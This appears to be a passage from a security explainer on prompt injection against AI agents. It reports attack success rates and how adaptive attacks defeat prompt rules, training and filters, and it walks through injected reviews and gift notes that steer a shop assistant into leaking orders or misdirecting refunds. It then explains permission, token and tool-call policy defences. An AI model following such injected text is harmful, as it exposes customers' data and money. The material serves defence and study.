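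Gray Swan has since published its own results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 percent, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, came last at 94.3 percent. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself, but it also works with the developers it ranks.

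OpenAI reports robustness rates for GPT-6 Sol of 99.99 percent against direct injection and 97.13 percent against indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). These are equivalent to failure rates of 0.01 percent and 2.87 percent. The figures are not a sound basis for ranking the model against Claude Opus 5. VentureBeat compared earlier system cards and found that OpenAI had tested one setting with attacks it already knew, while Anthropic had tested several settings and reported results both per attempt and per scenario.

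A model's resistance also varies with the task, so the shop would learn little about its support assistant from a coding score. In Anthropic's own tests without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 percent of attempts when it was writing code and 29.7 percent when it was using a web browser. With extended reasoning before each answer, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44 to 7.03 percent in coding but rose from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser.

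### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For the product review that works in 2 percent of sessions, this gives the 87 percent chance of at least one success over 100 customers. The chance passes 50 percent at the 35th attempt. Lowering the rate to 0.2 percent cuts the chance over 100 customers to 18 percent, but over 1,000 customers it is still about 86 percent. With a tenfold lower rate, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, and a popular product page can provide that many in a day.

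Independence is a strong assumption, and we can test it against published results. The fourth column of the table below applies the formula to the success rate on one attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
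| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The figures for the two older models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. Every observed rate is lower than predicted, and the absolute gap is largest where the attacker had many tries.

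Some situations are much easier to attack than others. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 operating a computer screen with extended reasoning, attacks succeeded in 0.54 percent of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successes occurred in a single scenario out of 14, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5 percent of the time. If every attempt had carried the same risk, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

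For the shop, a 2 percent success rate could mean that any review has a 2 percent chance of working in each session, or that 2 reviews in 100 work on every customer and the other 98 never work. Over 100 customers, a single review produces two successes on average in either case. In the first case, the chance of at least one success is 87 percent. In the second, there is only a 2 percent chance that the review works, but if it does, it affects all 100 customers. Real attacks probably fall somewhere between these cases, since customers who read the same review ask different questions about it.

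An attacker who learns from failures can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are stronger. The Decoder reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a public competition in 2025. A little over 62,000 attacks succeeded, about 3.4 percent, but every system failed at least once. Outside a competition, each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack.

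### How prompt rules, training and filters fail

Developers can try to make a model resist injected text by writing rules into the system prompt, training the model on examples of attacks, or filtering its inputs or outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences of these and related kinds, some designed to stop injection and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. Their programs proposed a text, scored the target's reaction, and used the better texts to produce new ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

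A rule in the system prompt is easy to add. One such defence, Spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With these defences, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but an adaptive search raised the success rate above 95 percent for both. One successful text presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. Repeating the task doesn't help against such a text, because the action doesn't appear to conflict with the task.

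Training makes a model more likely to ignore instructions in retrieved data. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96 percent. They attribute such failures to training on a fixed set of attacks, which leaves the model vulnerable to other kinds. In earlier work on image recognition, only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model gave meaningful protection.

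Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the successful attacks found by one of two automated tools. New attacks succeeded against the model trained on 7,132 attacks in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on 4,282. Chance could explain that gap in one small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools had mostly found rewordings of a few tricks.

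They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. Afterward, off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10 percent of the difficult tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar but larger effort, in which an automated attacker improves through self-play so that OpenAI can find and fix weaknesses before release.

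Filters are separate models that classify text as safe or suspicious. They stop many careless attacks without any change to the main model. But Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Another detector, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The attack succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time when it used no knowledge of how MELON works, and 95 percent of the time when it did.

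Unlike Ben, these attackers had plenty of computing power and could see the confidence score for every attempt on the filters. However, anyone can download some of these filters and practise on a private copy, so access to the scores is less unrealistic than it sounds.

Current frontier models have done much better under adaptive attack. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 scenarios. The attacker had learned on earlier models, so a newly trained one might do better. The computer-screen test is stronger evidence of progress, because the attacker could optimise directly against the test cases and still succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios.

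Anthropic's filters lowered the rates further, though unevenly. Its "auto mode" uses one filter on incoming tool results and another to block dangerous tool calls. In the browser test, auto mode cut the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5 to 0.08 percent. When the same model operated a computer screen, the incoming filter alone cut the rate only from 7.14 to 5.11 percent.

With auto mode on, none of the browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but that result applies only to the attacks tested. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes a commissioned test of auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool in which no attack succeeded, after which the researcher Johann Rehberger reported success rates of roughly 60 to 80 percent in a small sample of targeted attempts. If the commissioned test's 720 runs were independent, zero successes would make a true rate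 above about 0.4 percent unlikely for attacks of the same kind, but would not show how often other kinds succeed.

### What a more resistant model is worth

A model that is more resistant to injection makes fewer unauthorized requests. If 1,000 customers' sessions include a poisoned review, a model that follows it 30 percent of the time makes about 300 unauthorized requests, and one that follows it 0.2 percent of the time makes about two. Later checks then have fewer requests to catch, and staff can investigate two alerts far more carefully than 300.

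The model may also be the only protection where no permission rule applies. Ben's gift note could instruct the assistant to tell Ana that her parcel is lost and that she must pay again on another website. The assistant can write this without using a tool, so the shop has no tool call to refuse. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that his proposed control does not restrict text the model returns to a user. A model that treats the note as data, or a filter that detects the instruction, can still prevent the harm.

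This protection can make the assistant less useful. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can avoid following an injected instruction either by processing the text as data or by dropping it. Both look secure in a test that measures only whether the model obeyed. But honest emails and documents are full of requests, and if the assistant drops every sentence that reads like a command, Ana may never learn that the sender asked her to keep the parcel refrigerated. Filters can remove whole documents. In one of the tests that Help Net Security describes, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the specially trained model did, but it discarded every document it flagged, so the agent completed the user's task only 16.19 percent of the time.

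Surapani and colleagues add that attack success rates don't measure how much authority an injected instruction can use once the model follows it, and that the field has no standard benchmark for this. Suppose the shop's model follows injected text in only 0.2 percent of attacked sessions, but the service account can read 10,000 records. If each success exposes all of them, an attacked session exposes 20 records on average. A model that follows injected text in 5 percent of attacked sessions, but can read only the signed-in customer's record, exposes an average of 0.05 records per attacked session, or 1/400 as many.

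## How can the user's own permissions limit the agent?

An assistant that can read only the signed-in customer's record can't expose anyone else's, even if the model follows every injected instruction. The shop's assistant has no such limit, because its service account can read all 10,000 records no matter who is in the chat. To add one, the shop has to restrict each tool call to what both Ana and the assistant are allowed to do.

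### The intersection rule

An agent should be able to do only what three sets of rights all allow:

```
effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ needs of the task
```

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, which keeps only what the sets have in common. Surapani and colleagues explain that the user's rights and the agent's rights must both count because a company may offer tools that a particular user has no authority to use, and a user may ask for something the company forbids. They also require every action to stay within what the user delegated, which is the purpose of the task limit.

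Suppose Ana asks where her parcel is.

| Action | May Ana do it? | May the assistant? | Does the task need it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read Ben's orders | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Refund Ana's order | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change Ana's password | Yes | No | No | Refused |

The shop's current design doesn't check the user's permissions, so Ben can get Ana's orders. ServiceNow's agents were limited to the user's permissions but not to the task of categorizing one ticket, so a stranger's text could make them do anything the administrator was allowed to do.

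The hardest part is determining what access a task needs. Software can look up what Ana and the assistant may do, but no database lists what each question requires. If the model decides, text in a gift note can cause it to treat a refund as part of the task. The shop can use ordinary code to approximate the task's needs by starting every chat with read access and adding the refund right only when Ana presses a refund button beside an order. This still allows more access than necessary, since the assistant can read all her orders during a chat about one parcel.

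### Identity from the session

The user's rights limit the agent only if the application knows who the user is. Here are two versions of the order tool:

```
# Unsafe: the model supplies the customer number
function get_orders(customer_id):
    return orders where owner = customer_id

# Safe: the application takes it from the signed-in session
function get_orders():
    return orders where owner = session.customer_id
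```

The unsafe function receives a number but no record of where it came from. The model may have copied 2041 from Ana's login details, a message Ben typed or a product review. Adding an argument such as `requested_by` wouldn't help, because the model would write that too. In the safe version, the server sets the session's customer number when Ana signs in. Injected text can make the model call the function at the wrong moment, but the function still returns Ana's orders.

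The Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer has sessions of its own, so a server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, gives the agent a reference called a handle. The agent sends it back as an ordinary tool argument. MCP's *Security Best Practices* says a server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing the cart under both the handle and a user ID taken from a verified token. If Ben then presents Ana's handle, the server looks for a cart under Ben's ID and finds nothing.

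### Two versions of a medical assistant

Quarkslab built its medical assistant with two endpoints, or addresses where the website could send a chat message. At the vulnerable endpoint, the lookup tool fetched the record for whichever patient number the model supplied. At the secured endpoint, the tool compared that number with the patient number in the login session. The testers signed in as John Doe, patient 1, and tried to get another patient's history.

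| Endpoint | System prompt | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | No rule about other patients | Plain request | Another patient's history |
| Vulnerable | Only the signed-in patient's records | Same plain request | No access |
| Vulnerable | Only the signed-in patient's records | Instructions hidden in a research file | Patient 2's data |
| Secured | No rule about other patients | Instructions hidden in a research file | Access denied |

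The hidden instructions worked against the vulnerable endpoint even with the stricter prompt, while the secured endpoint blocked them even with the weaker one. Quarkslab used a single small model from 2024 and did not report repeated trials, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the injection succeeds. The refusal doesn't depend on the model, though, because the endpoint's comparison would reject a request for patient 2 from any model.

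Quarkslab also offers a shorter fix, which removes the patient number from the tool's arguments. A request for patient 2 would then return John's own history. The longer version produces a refusal that staff can log and investigate, and a developer can extend it to doctors, who may open several patients' records. The shorter version has less code in which to make a mistake.

### Delegated tokens

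Both fixes work because the tool can read the login session. If the shop keeps its orders in a separate service, that service doesn't receive Ana's session cookie. The application can instead send a delegated token, a credential that lets an agent act for a named user within stated limits.

When Ana signs in, the shop's authorization server gives the application an access token in her name. The application keeps this token out of the model's context so that an injected instruction can't get the model to reveal it.

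When the model proposes `get_orders`, the application exchanges Ana's token for one that suits this call. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard also known as RFC 8693, defines the procedure. The request must include a subject token, which identifies the person the work is for. It can also include an actor token, which identifies the program doing the work. The authorization server validates the request and issues a new token.

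If the application sends only Ana's token, the new token names only Ana. The standard calls this impersonation, because the order service can't distinguish the assistant from Ana. If the application also sends an actor token, the server can issue a token that names both Ana and the assistant, which the standard calls delegation. The order service needs both names to combine Ana's rights with the assistant's.

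The application also says where it will use the token. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig (2020), in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), define request parameters for this purpose. The authorization server can then restrict the token to that recipient. In simplified form, the resulting token contains:

```
sub:    customer 2041             (the user)
act:    support assistant         (the agent)
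aud:    order service             (the only valid recipient)
scope:  orders:read               (the kind of action)
exp:    60 seconds after issue    (the expiry time)
```

The scope excludes refunds but doesn't specify whose orders the assistant may read, so the order service must compare each order's owner with the token's `sub` claim. If the service checks only the signature, recipient, expiry time and scope, any customer's valid token will give access to every customer's orders.

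A token that lists two scopes and two services grants both scopes at both services. The shop can avoid this by using one token to read orders and another to request a refund.

The 60-second lifetime matches an example in the standard, although another example there lasts an hour. A short lifetime matters partly because the tokens issued in exchange may keep working until they expire, even if the server cancels Ana's original token when she signs out. The standard doesn't require the server to cancel them too.

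Making credentials expire protects better against theft than against a hijacked agent. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an agent that reads server metrics, queries a database, opens support tickets and sends messages. It would normally hold four lasting credentials. In his design, a separate program called a broker guards the credentials and issues a token for one purpose at a time, such as a 60-second token for reading metrics. He argues that an attacker who takes over the agent while it holds that token can't reach the other three services.

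That is true of an attacker who only copies the token, but the hijacked agent can ask the broker for the next one, and the broker approves low-risk requests automatically. The protection then depends on whether the broker's policy detects that the request doesn't fit the task. Hartman is promoting his own draft standard for such brokers, and he illustrates the benefit with a scenario, not a test.

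### Why a service should not pass a token on

Suppose the shop puts its tools on an MCP server that calls a separate payment service. The easiest design is to forward Ana's token unchanged. The payment service then has to accept a token that the authorization server issued for the MCP server, so it can no longer enforce the rule that each token is valid for only one recipient. Anyone who steals the token from a log or a compromised tool can use it at both services.

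The Model Context Protocol guidance calls this token passthrough and connects it to the confused deputy. The payment service may accept the token as if it came from the MCP server, or as if the server had validated it. Its logs may also show the wrong program as the source of the request, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

In the July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) forbids a server from accepting or passing on any token not meant for it. The agent's software must name the intended server both when it asks for the user's approval and when it requests the token, and the server must confirm that the token is meant for it. If the server calls another service on the user's behalf, it needs a separate token from that service's authorization server, according to the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), which also recommends short-lived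 tokens.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only web connections. A server that exchanges data directly with a program on the same computer takes its credentials from its environment instead. The restriction to one recipient works only if the authorization server supports it, and the agent's software may not be able to find out whether it does. *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), an individual proposal to the IETF and not an agreed standard, attributes this to OAuth having no practical standard way to confirm that a token is valid for the intended service.

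Permissions can also accumulate. Under the specification, an agent should request only the scopes it needs, but when a later action needs another scope, the agent should request it together with all the earlier ones so that previous functions keep working. If Ana asks for a refund and then asks about another parcel, the assistant may still hold the refund scope when it reads Ben's gift note. Separate tokens for separate tasks would limit the agent more strictly but require more requests and perhaps more approvals from Ana.

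MCP also has servers that connect many agents to an outside service under one fixed application name. These servers must ask the user to approve each new program separately before contacting the service. Once Ana has approved the fixed name, her browser may keep a cookie that makes the service skip its approval page. Without the server's own check, Ben could register his program with the server, send Ana a link, and get access in her name if she clicks it. This resembles the earlier attack on sign-in codes, except that Ana sees no approval page.

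A server could follow all these rules and still return Ben's orders to Ana, because the specification covers tokens and connections, not who owns each record. Servers also might not follow the rules. Before this revision, Zhou and colleagues found many live servers with no authentication.

### Filtering before the model reads

Once the order service knows that the request is for Ana, it has to keep other customers' rows out of the result. Developers can write that condition into every query, but they may forget one. Many databases let them attach it to the table instead:

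```
rule on table orders:
    return a row only if row.customer_id = connection.customer_id
```

The database applies this row-level rule to every query on the table, including any written without an ownership check. In Baig and colleagues' example, 30 such rules, one per table, could replace up to 600 separate conditions.

The rule works only if the connection carries the right customer number. Applications often reuse database connections, so the shop must set the number for each request. Otherwise, Ben may get a connection that still carries Ana's number. If the assistant writes its own database commands, the shop must also prevent it from running one that changes the number. Administrator accounts often bypass row-level rules, so the assistant must connect through an ordinary account.

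Document search needs an equivalent rule that limits it to passages whose labels allow Ana to read them. Filtering the results after the search, but before they reach the model, also keeps other people's text out of the context, but it can leave the model too little to work with. If nine of the ten closest passages belong to other customers, the model receives only one, even though Ana may have nine more that would have helped.

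Filtering after the model has read the text is too late. Suppose the model receives Ben's complaint during Ana's session, and a filter checks the finished answer for his details. The filter would have to recognise them even if the model had paraphrased or translated them. The model may also have put them into a tool call before it wrote an answer, and any instructions injected into the complaint may already have influenced what it did for Ana. If the software filters before the model reads anything, it only has to compare an owner's number with Ana's.

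With this filter, the assistant can no longer use the solution in Ana's complaint to help Ben with the same problem. The shop could have staff write up common solutions without personal details and mark those texts as readable by everyone.

### Narrowing authority from agent to agent

When one agent hands work to another, the receiving agent should get no more authority than the sender holds, and usually less:

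```
rights after the handover ⊆ rights before the handover
```

In the invoice attack that Surapani and colleagues describe, the user gave the orchestrator permission only to read an inbox. If the finance agent could use only a token derived from that permission, the token would not allow payments, whatever instructions the malicious email contained. The payment service would also have to require this token and reject the finance agent's own, broader credential.

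Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge, as when two agents pass work to the same sub-agent. If that sub-agent works for Ana and Ben at once and combines their permissions, it can use Ana's authority to carry out Ben's request, so it needs to keep their tokens separate.

Token exchange can give the new token a narrower scope than the old one, but doesn't have to. Jones and colleagues leave that decision to the authorization server. A token can list every agent in the chain, with the earlier ones included only as a history. The service that receives the token must base its access decision on the user and the current agent alone.

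Two proposals from 2026 try to fill this gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard lacks common rules for preserving and validating such a chain across successive exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way for several kinds of token to represent agents that act for people. Both are individual drafts, so developers can't yet assume that different companies' products will interpret a chain the same way.

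*Delegation Without Trust* points to an older alternative, tokens called macaroons. Any holder can add restrictions to a macaroon before passing it on but can't remove existing ones. An orchestrator could therefore add "read only" to its token before passing it to the sub-agent, and the sub-agent could not restore the right to make payments.

### What *Delegation Without Trust* tested

The paper requires that an agent be unable to exceed the authority delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. From this requirement it derives four attacks: misusing an agent's legitimate authority, reusing a stolen token elsewhere, gaining permissions beyond the task, and taking over a sub-agent that has too much authority.

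All four attacks succeeded in the paper's simulation with one shared credential, as expected from that design. The paper also rates the three frameworks it audited as vulnerable to all four by default. Based on the text of the July 2026 MCP specification, it rates MCP as partly protected against stolen tokens and vulnerable to the other three attacks. The paper's two summaries of MCP's coverage disagree about key rotation, revocation and audit records, so those details need checking against the specification.

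They then wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. At each handover, it issues a narrower, short-lived token that works only for the receiving program. It also checks every tool call, using code that runs outside the model. The broker stopped all four attacks and 11 attempts to defeat its own design. It accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens, though this mainly rules out coding errors, because a random guess has practically no chance of matching a cryptographic signature.

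In the simulation, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 with one shared credential. According to the paper, the size of this reduction depends on the size of the test environment. The more useful result is that the number of reachable actions depended only on the sub-agent's task, so it would not grow if the company added more tools.

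One attack succeeded, as expected. A stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the identity of the program that owned it. The broker therefore relies on another system to identify the calling program.

Each authorization decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is far too short to include a trip across a network. A separate broker would add that trip to every call, but the delay should still be small compared with the time a model takes to respond. The broker has not been connected to any of the frameworks or tested with a live model. Its code has not been released, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

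The broker blocks a confused deputy only when the action falls outside the delegated authority. If Ana's token allows the assistant to read her orders, the broker will allow that read even when Ben's gift note prompted it. Kale makes the same point in SC Media about narrow, short-lived credentials in general. Stopping such misuse requires other controls. A scope such as `refunds:create` also cannot limit which card may receive the money, because that requires checking the argument's value.

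### Where the rule is hard to apply

Some older systems don't distinguish between users. Suppose the shop's warehouse program accepts one password and gives anyone who has it access to every parcel. The program can't use Ana's token to limit access. The shop can put a small service in front of it that verifies the token, looks up which parcels are Ana's, and only then uses the shared password. The shop must also block every other route to the warehouse program, because only this service checks who owns a parcel.

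Background agents run when no user is signed in. The shop might have one that looks for late parcels every night and writes to the affected customers. For such cases, Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue a refresh token, which lets a program get new access tokens after the user has left. But keeping refresh tokens for 10,000 customers would give a thief a very valuable target.

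The nightly agent could use its own identity instead, but the user's rights would then no longer limit it. The shop would have to restrict it more tightly by other means, such as by letting it read dispatch dates and email addresses but not gift notes. The shop could also have the agent handle each customer in a separate model session, with the row-level rule set to that customer. Malicious text in Ben's order would then never be in the same context as Ana's data.

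The rule also gives little protection when users have more rights than they need. If customer-service employees may open all 10,000 records, an agent with the same rights can read them all. Companies may have tolerated this because an employee opens records one at a time, but an agent can read thousands in a session. The shop could reduce its employees' rights, but they need access to whichever customer's record the next call requires. A more practical limit is to give the agent a token that covers only the customer whose case the employee has opened on screen. The employee's click, not the model, sets the customer number.

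## How can each tool call be checked before it runs?

If Ben's gift note makes the model propose refunding Ana's order to Ben's card, Ana's delegated token won't stop the refund, because the token is valid and the order is hers. The shop has to check the values in the call after the model writes them and before any money moves.

### Deciding and enforcing

Engineers usually divide this job between two components. The policy decision point compares a proposed call with the shop's rules and returns "allow" or "deny". The policy enforcement point intercepts each call, sends it to the decision point, and runs the tool only if the answer is "allow". This split lets the shop change its refund rules without rewriting the code that runs the tools.

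The rules don't protect the tool if a call can reach it by another route. Suppose the assistant can run code that can read the password for the payment service. Injected text could then make the model write a program that issues the refund directly. The enforcement point should therefore be the only component with access to the password.

Surapani and colleagues list six places to put an enforcement point and describe a trade-off between them. A check beside the model can use Ana's message and the earlier steps of the task, but it misses calls that take another route. A check inside the payment service covers every route, but it may receive only a credential, an amount and a card number, with no sign that a gift note prompted the request. They recommend several layers, in which software near the model removes irrelevant tools, a wrapper around each tool checks the arguments, and the service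 itself confirms the final operation.

### Why the rules can't come from the model

The check is useful only if the attacker can't influence the rules. If the model could add cards to the list of permitted destinations, Ben's note could make it add his card and then request the refund, and both steps would pass. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires the operator to write the policy and store it where the model can't change it.

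His requirement also covers indirect routes, so no part of the policy may come from a model's output, including when staff draft the rules, the application sets up a session, or the software refreshes a list. The policy must stay fixed for the whole conversation.

An attacker can also get around a check indirectly by changing the data it relies on. Suppose the shop permits refunds to any card saved to Ana's account, and the assistant has a tool that saves new cards there. The gift note can make the model save Ben's card, and the next conversation will load it from the shop's own database as a permitted destination. The shop can prevent this by allowing refunds only to the card that paid for the order, provided no tool can alter the payment record.

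### One refund allowed and one denied

Mellafe Zuvic wrote ScopeGate, a small open-source program, to supply the check that his audit found missing from agent frameworks. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
function decide(call, context, policy):
    if call.name not in policy.tools:            DENY (unknown tool)
    rule = policy.tools[call.name]
    for each argument that has an allowed list:
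        if its value is not in the list:         DENY (value)
    if the tool moves money:
        if amount is not a finite number
           between 0 and rule.ceiling:           DENY (money)
    if the tool needs an idempotency key
       and context contains none:                DENY (repetition)
    ALLOW
    if any error occurs along the way:           DENY (error)
```

Suppose the shop adds an `amount` argument to `refund` so that it can give partial refunds. Ana bought a kettle for €40 with a card ending in 4417, and she presses the refund button beside that order, number 5532. The application uses the payment record to write a rule for this chat. The order number must be 5532, the destination must be that card, and the amount may not exceed €40. Ana asks for her money back, and the model proposes a refund to her card. In a second version of the chat, the model reads Ben's gift note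 and proposes a refund to his card, ending in 9026.

| Stage | `refund(5532, card 4417, 40)` | `refund(5532, card 9026, 40)` |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool in the policy? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the argument values allowed? | Yes, both | No, the card is not on the list |
| Is the amount within the limit? | Yes | Not reached |
| Is there a key against repetition? | Yes | Not reached |
| Result | Allowed, and Ana gets €40 | Denied, and the tool never runs |

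The idempotency key is a unique reference for one intended payment. If the model loops and sends the same refund five times, the payment service can detect the repeated key and pay only once. The application creates the key when Ana presses the button, so the model can't generate a new one for each attempt. ScopeGate only confirms that a key is present, so the shop still relies on the payment service to detect repeats.

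Because ScopeGate denies by default, a call with a misspelled tool name fails at the first stage. ScopeGate also denies the call if the checking code hits an error, so an attacker can't get a call through by crashing the check.

Developers can make two mistakes that the algorithm won't catch. The first is to make a list too broad. The algorithm checks each argument only against its own list, so if the shop listed every customer's card as a permitted destination, a refund of Ana's order to Ben's card would pass. The rule works here because the application writes it for a single order. The second mistake is to leave an argument without a list, which means it goes unchecked. The default protects against a forgotten tool but not a forgotten argument, so if a developer restricts `order_id` but forgets `destination`, the refund can go to any destination.

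### What ScopeGate's tests establish

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 fixed ways of getting an unauthorized call past ScopeGate's check, and none worked. The attempts included invisible characters in an account name, lookalike letters from other alphabets, values of the wrong type, altered tool names, unusual amounts and missing keys.

The fixed tests had exposed an error in an earlier version. Computers represent the result of an invalid calculation with a value called NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison of size with NaN is false. The earlier code refused an amount only if it was greater than the limit, so NaN passed. The current code requires the amount to be a finite number within the range, which excludes NaN.

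He then used the model GLM-5.2 as an attacker for 40 rounds and told it after each denial which rule had blocked the call. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 harmless ones. ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized calls and allowed the 2 harmless ones. In a separate test with two other models, ScopeGate denied none of 10 legitimate calls.

These numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. One model wrote all 29 attempts in response to one program's feedback, so they aren't a random sample of independent attacks. Even if they were, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 10 percent. A success rate is also an awkward measure for deterministic code, because an attack using an overlooked value like NaN works every time once somebody finds it. The same person wrote the program, the policy and the fixed attacks, and the payments were simulated.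 But anyone can download the code, rerun the tests and read the short algorithm in full, which is probably a better reason to trust it than the lack of successful attacks.

The 10 legitimate calls are even weaker evidence of how often the check would get in customers' way. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a similar project, reports a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks in which a strict list of permitted payees lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 percent, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The attack failed against both models even without the list, so in this test the list only made the agent less useful. That test was small too, with 20 combinations of task and attack per condition.

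### Working out permissions for each task

The shop can write one refund rule by hand because every refund works the same way. A general office assistant handles thousands of different requests, so nobody can write a policy for each one beforehand. Two research systems are designed to generate the policy automatically.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) builds on the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already define. The agent submits a plan of its tool calls. MiniScope gives each scope a weight, which is higher if the scope permits more kinds of call, and finds the set of scopes that covers the plan with the lowest total weight. It then prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't yet have, for one operation, for the session or permanently. After that, it blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

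The calculation is needed because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 available operations can run under scopes on more than one branch of the hierarchy. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70 to 83 percent of the time and open models 20 to 34 percent. "Smallest" depends on the measure, though. If size is the number of operations permitted, a scope that permits one destructive action is smaller than a scope that permits five harmless ones, although developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one best answer.

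MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent to the agent's running time. But it can't stop the refund to Ben's card, because once Ana has approved refunds, a refund call with a different destination falls under the same scope. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their claims.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write rules about argument values as well as tools, and have a language model draft them. If Ana asks where her parcel is, the drafting model receives her request and the list of tools, and permits only `get_orders`. As the agent works, the drafting model can propose changes. A solver, which is a program that tests logical formulas, compares the two versions:

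```
calls allowed by new policy ⊆ calls allowed by old policy   → apply
otherwise                                                   → require approval
```

If the gift note leads the drafting model to add `refund`, the new policy allows calls that the old one did not, so the change needs approval. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once. Removal isn't always harmless, since a policy that lets the agent message anyone could shrink to one that lets it message only the attacker. But the attacker gains no permission the agent didn't already have.

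Progent breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of the policy may come from a model. Its designers respond that the model drafts the first version before it reads any outside text, and that later text can't add permissions without approval. That is a good answer if the user is honest and typed the whole request. It doesn't help against Ben, because a policy drafted from his request for Ana's orders may let him see them. Zhu and colleagues add that even an honest user may paste in web page text that contains an attack. The shop would have to put its ownership check in the operator's fixed rules, which Progent can apply before the drafted ones.

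Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB, with little change in how many tasks the agent completed. In these runs, the system automatically approved every proposed expansion, to represent a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore had no effect on these results, which mainly measure how well GPT-4o, a model from 2024, drafted the rules. On AgentDojo, the first draft of the rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. With a human reviewer, the rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer who would reject any malicious recipient.

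Progent also held up when attackers told the drafting model to permit more tools, with the attack success rate rising only slightly. However, two of the three attacks used a fixed phrase, and the tests involved far less effort than the human and automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran against other defences.

| | ScopeGate | MiniScope | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules restrict | Tools, listed argument values, amounts | Groups of operations | Tools and argument values |
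| Who writes them | The operator | Software, from the services' scopes and the agent's plan | A language model, plus optional fixed rules |
| Who can add permissions | The operator, between conversations | The user | Whoever approves expansions |
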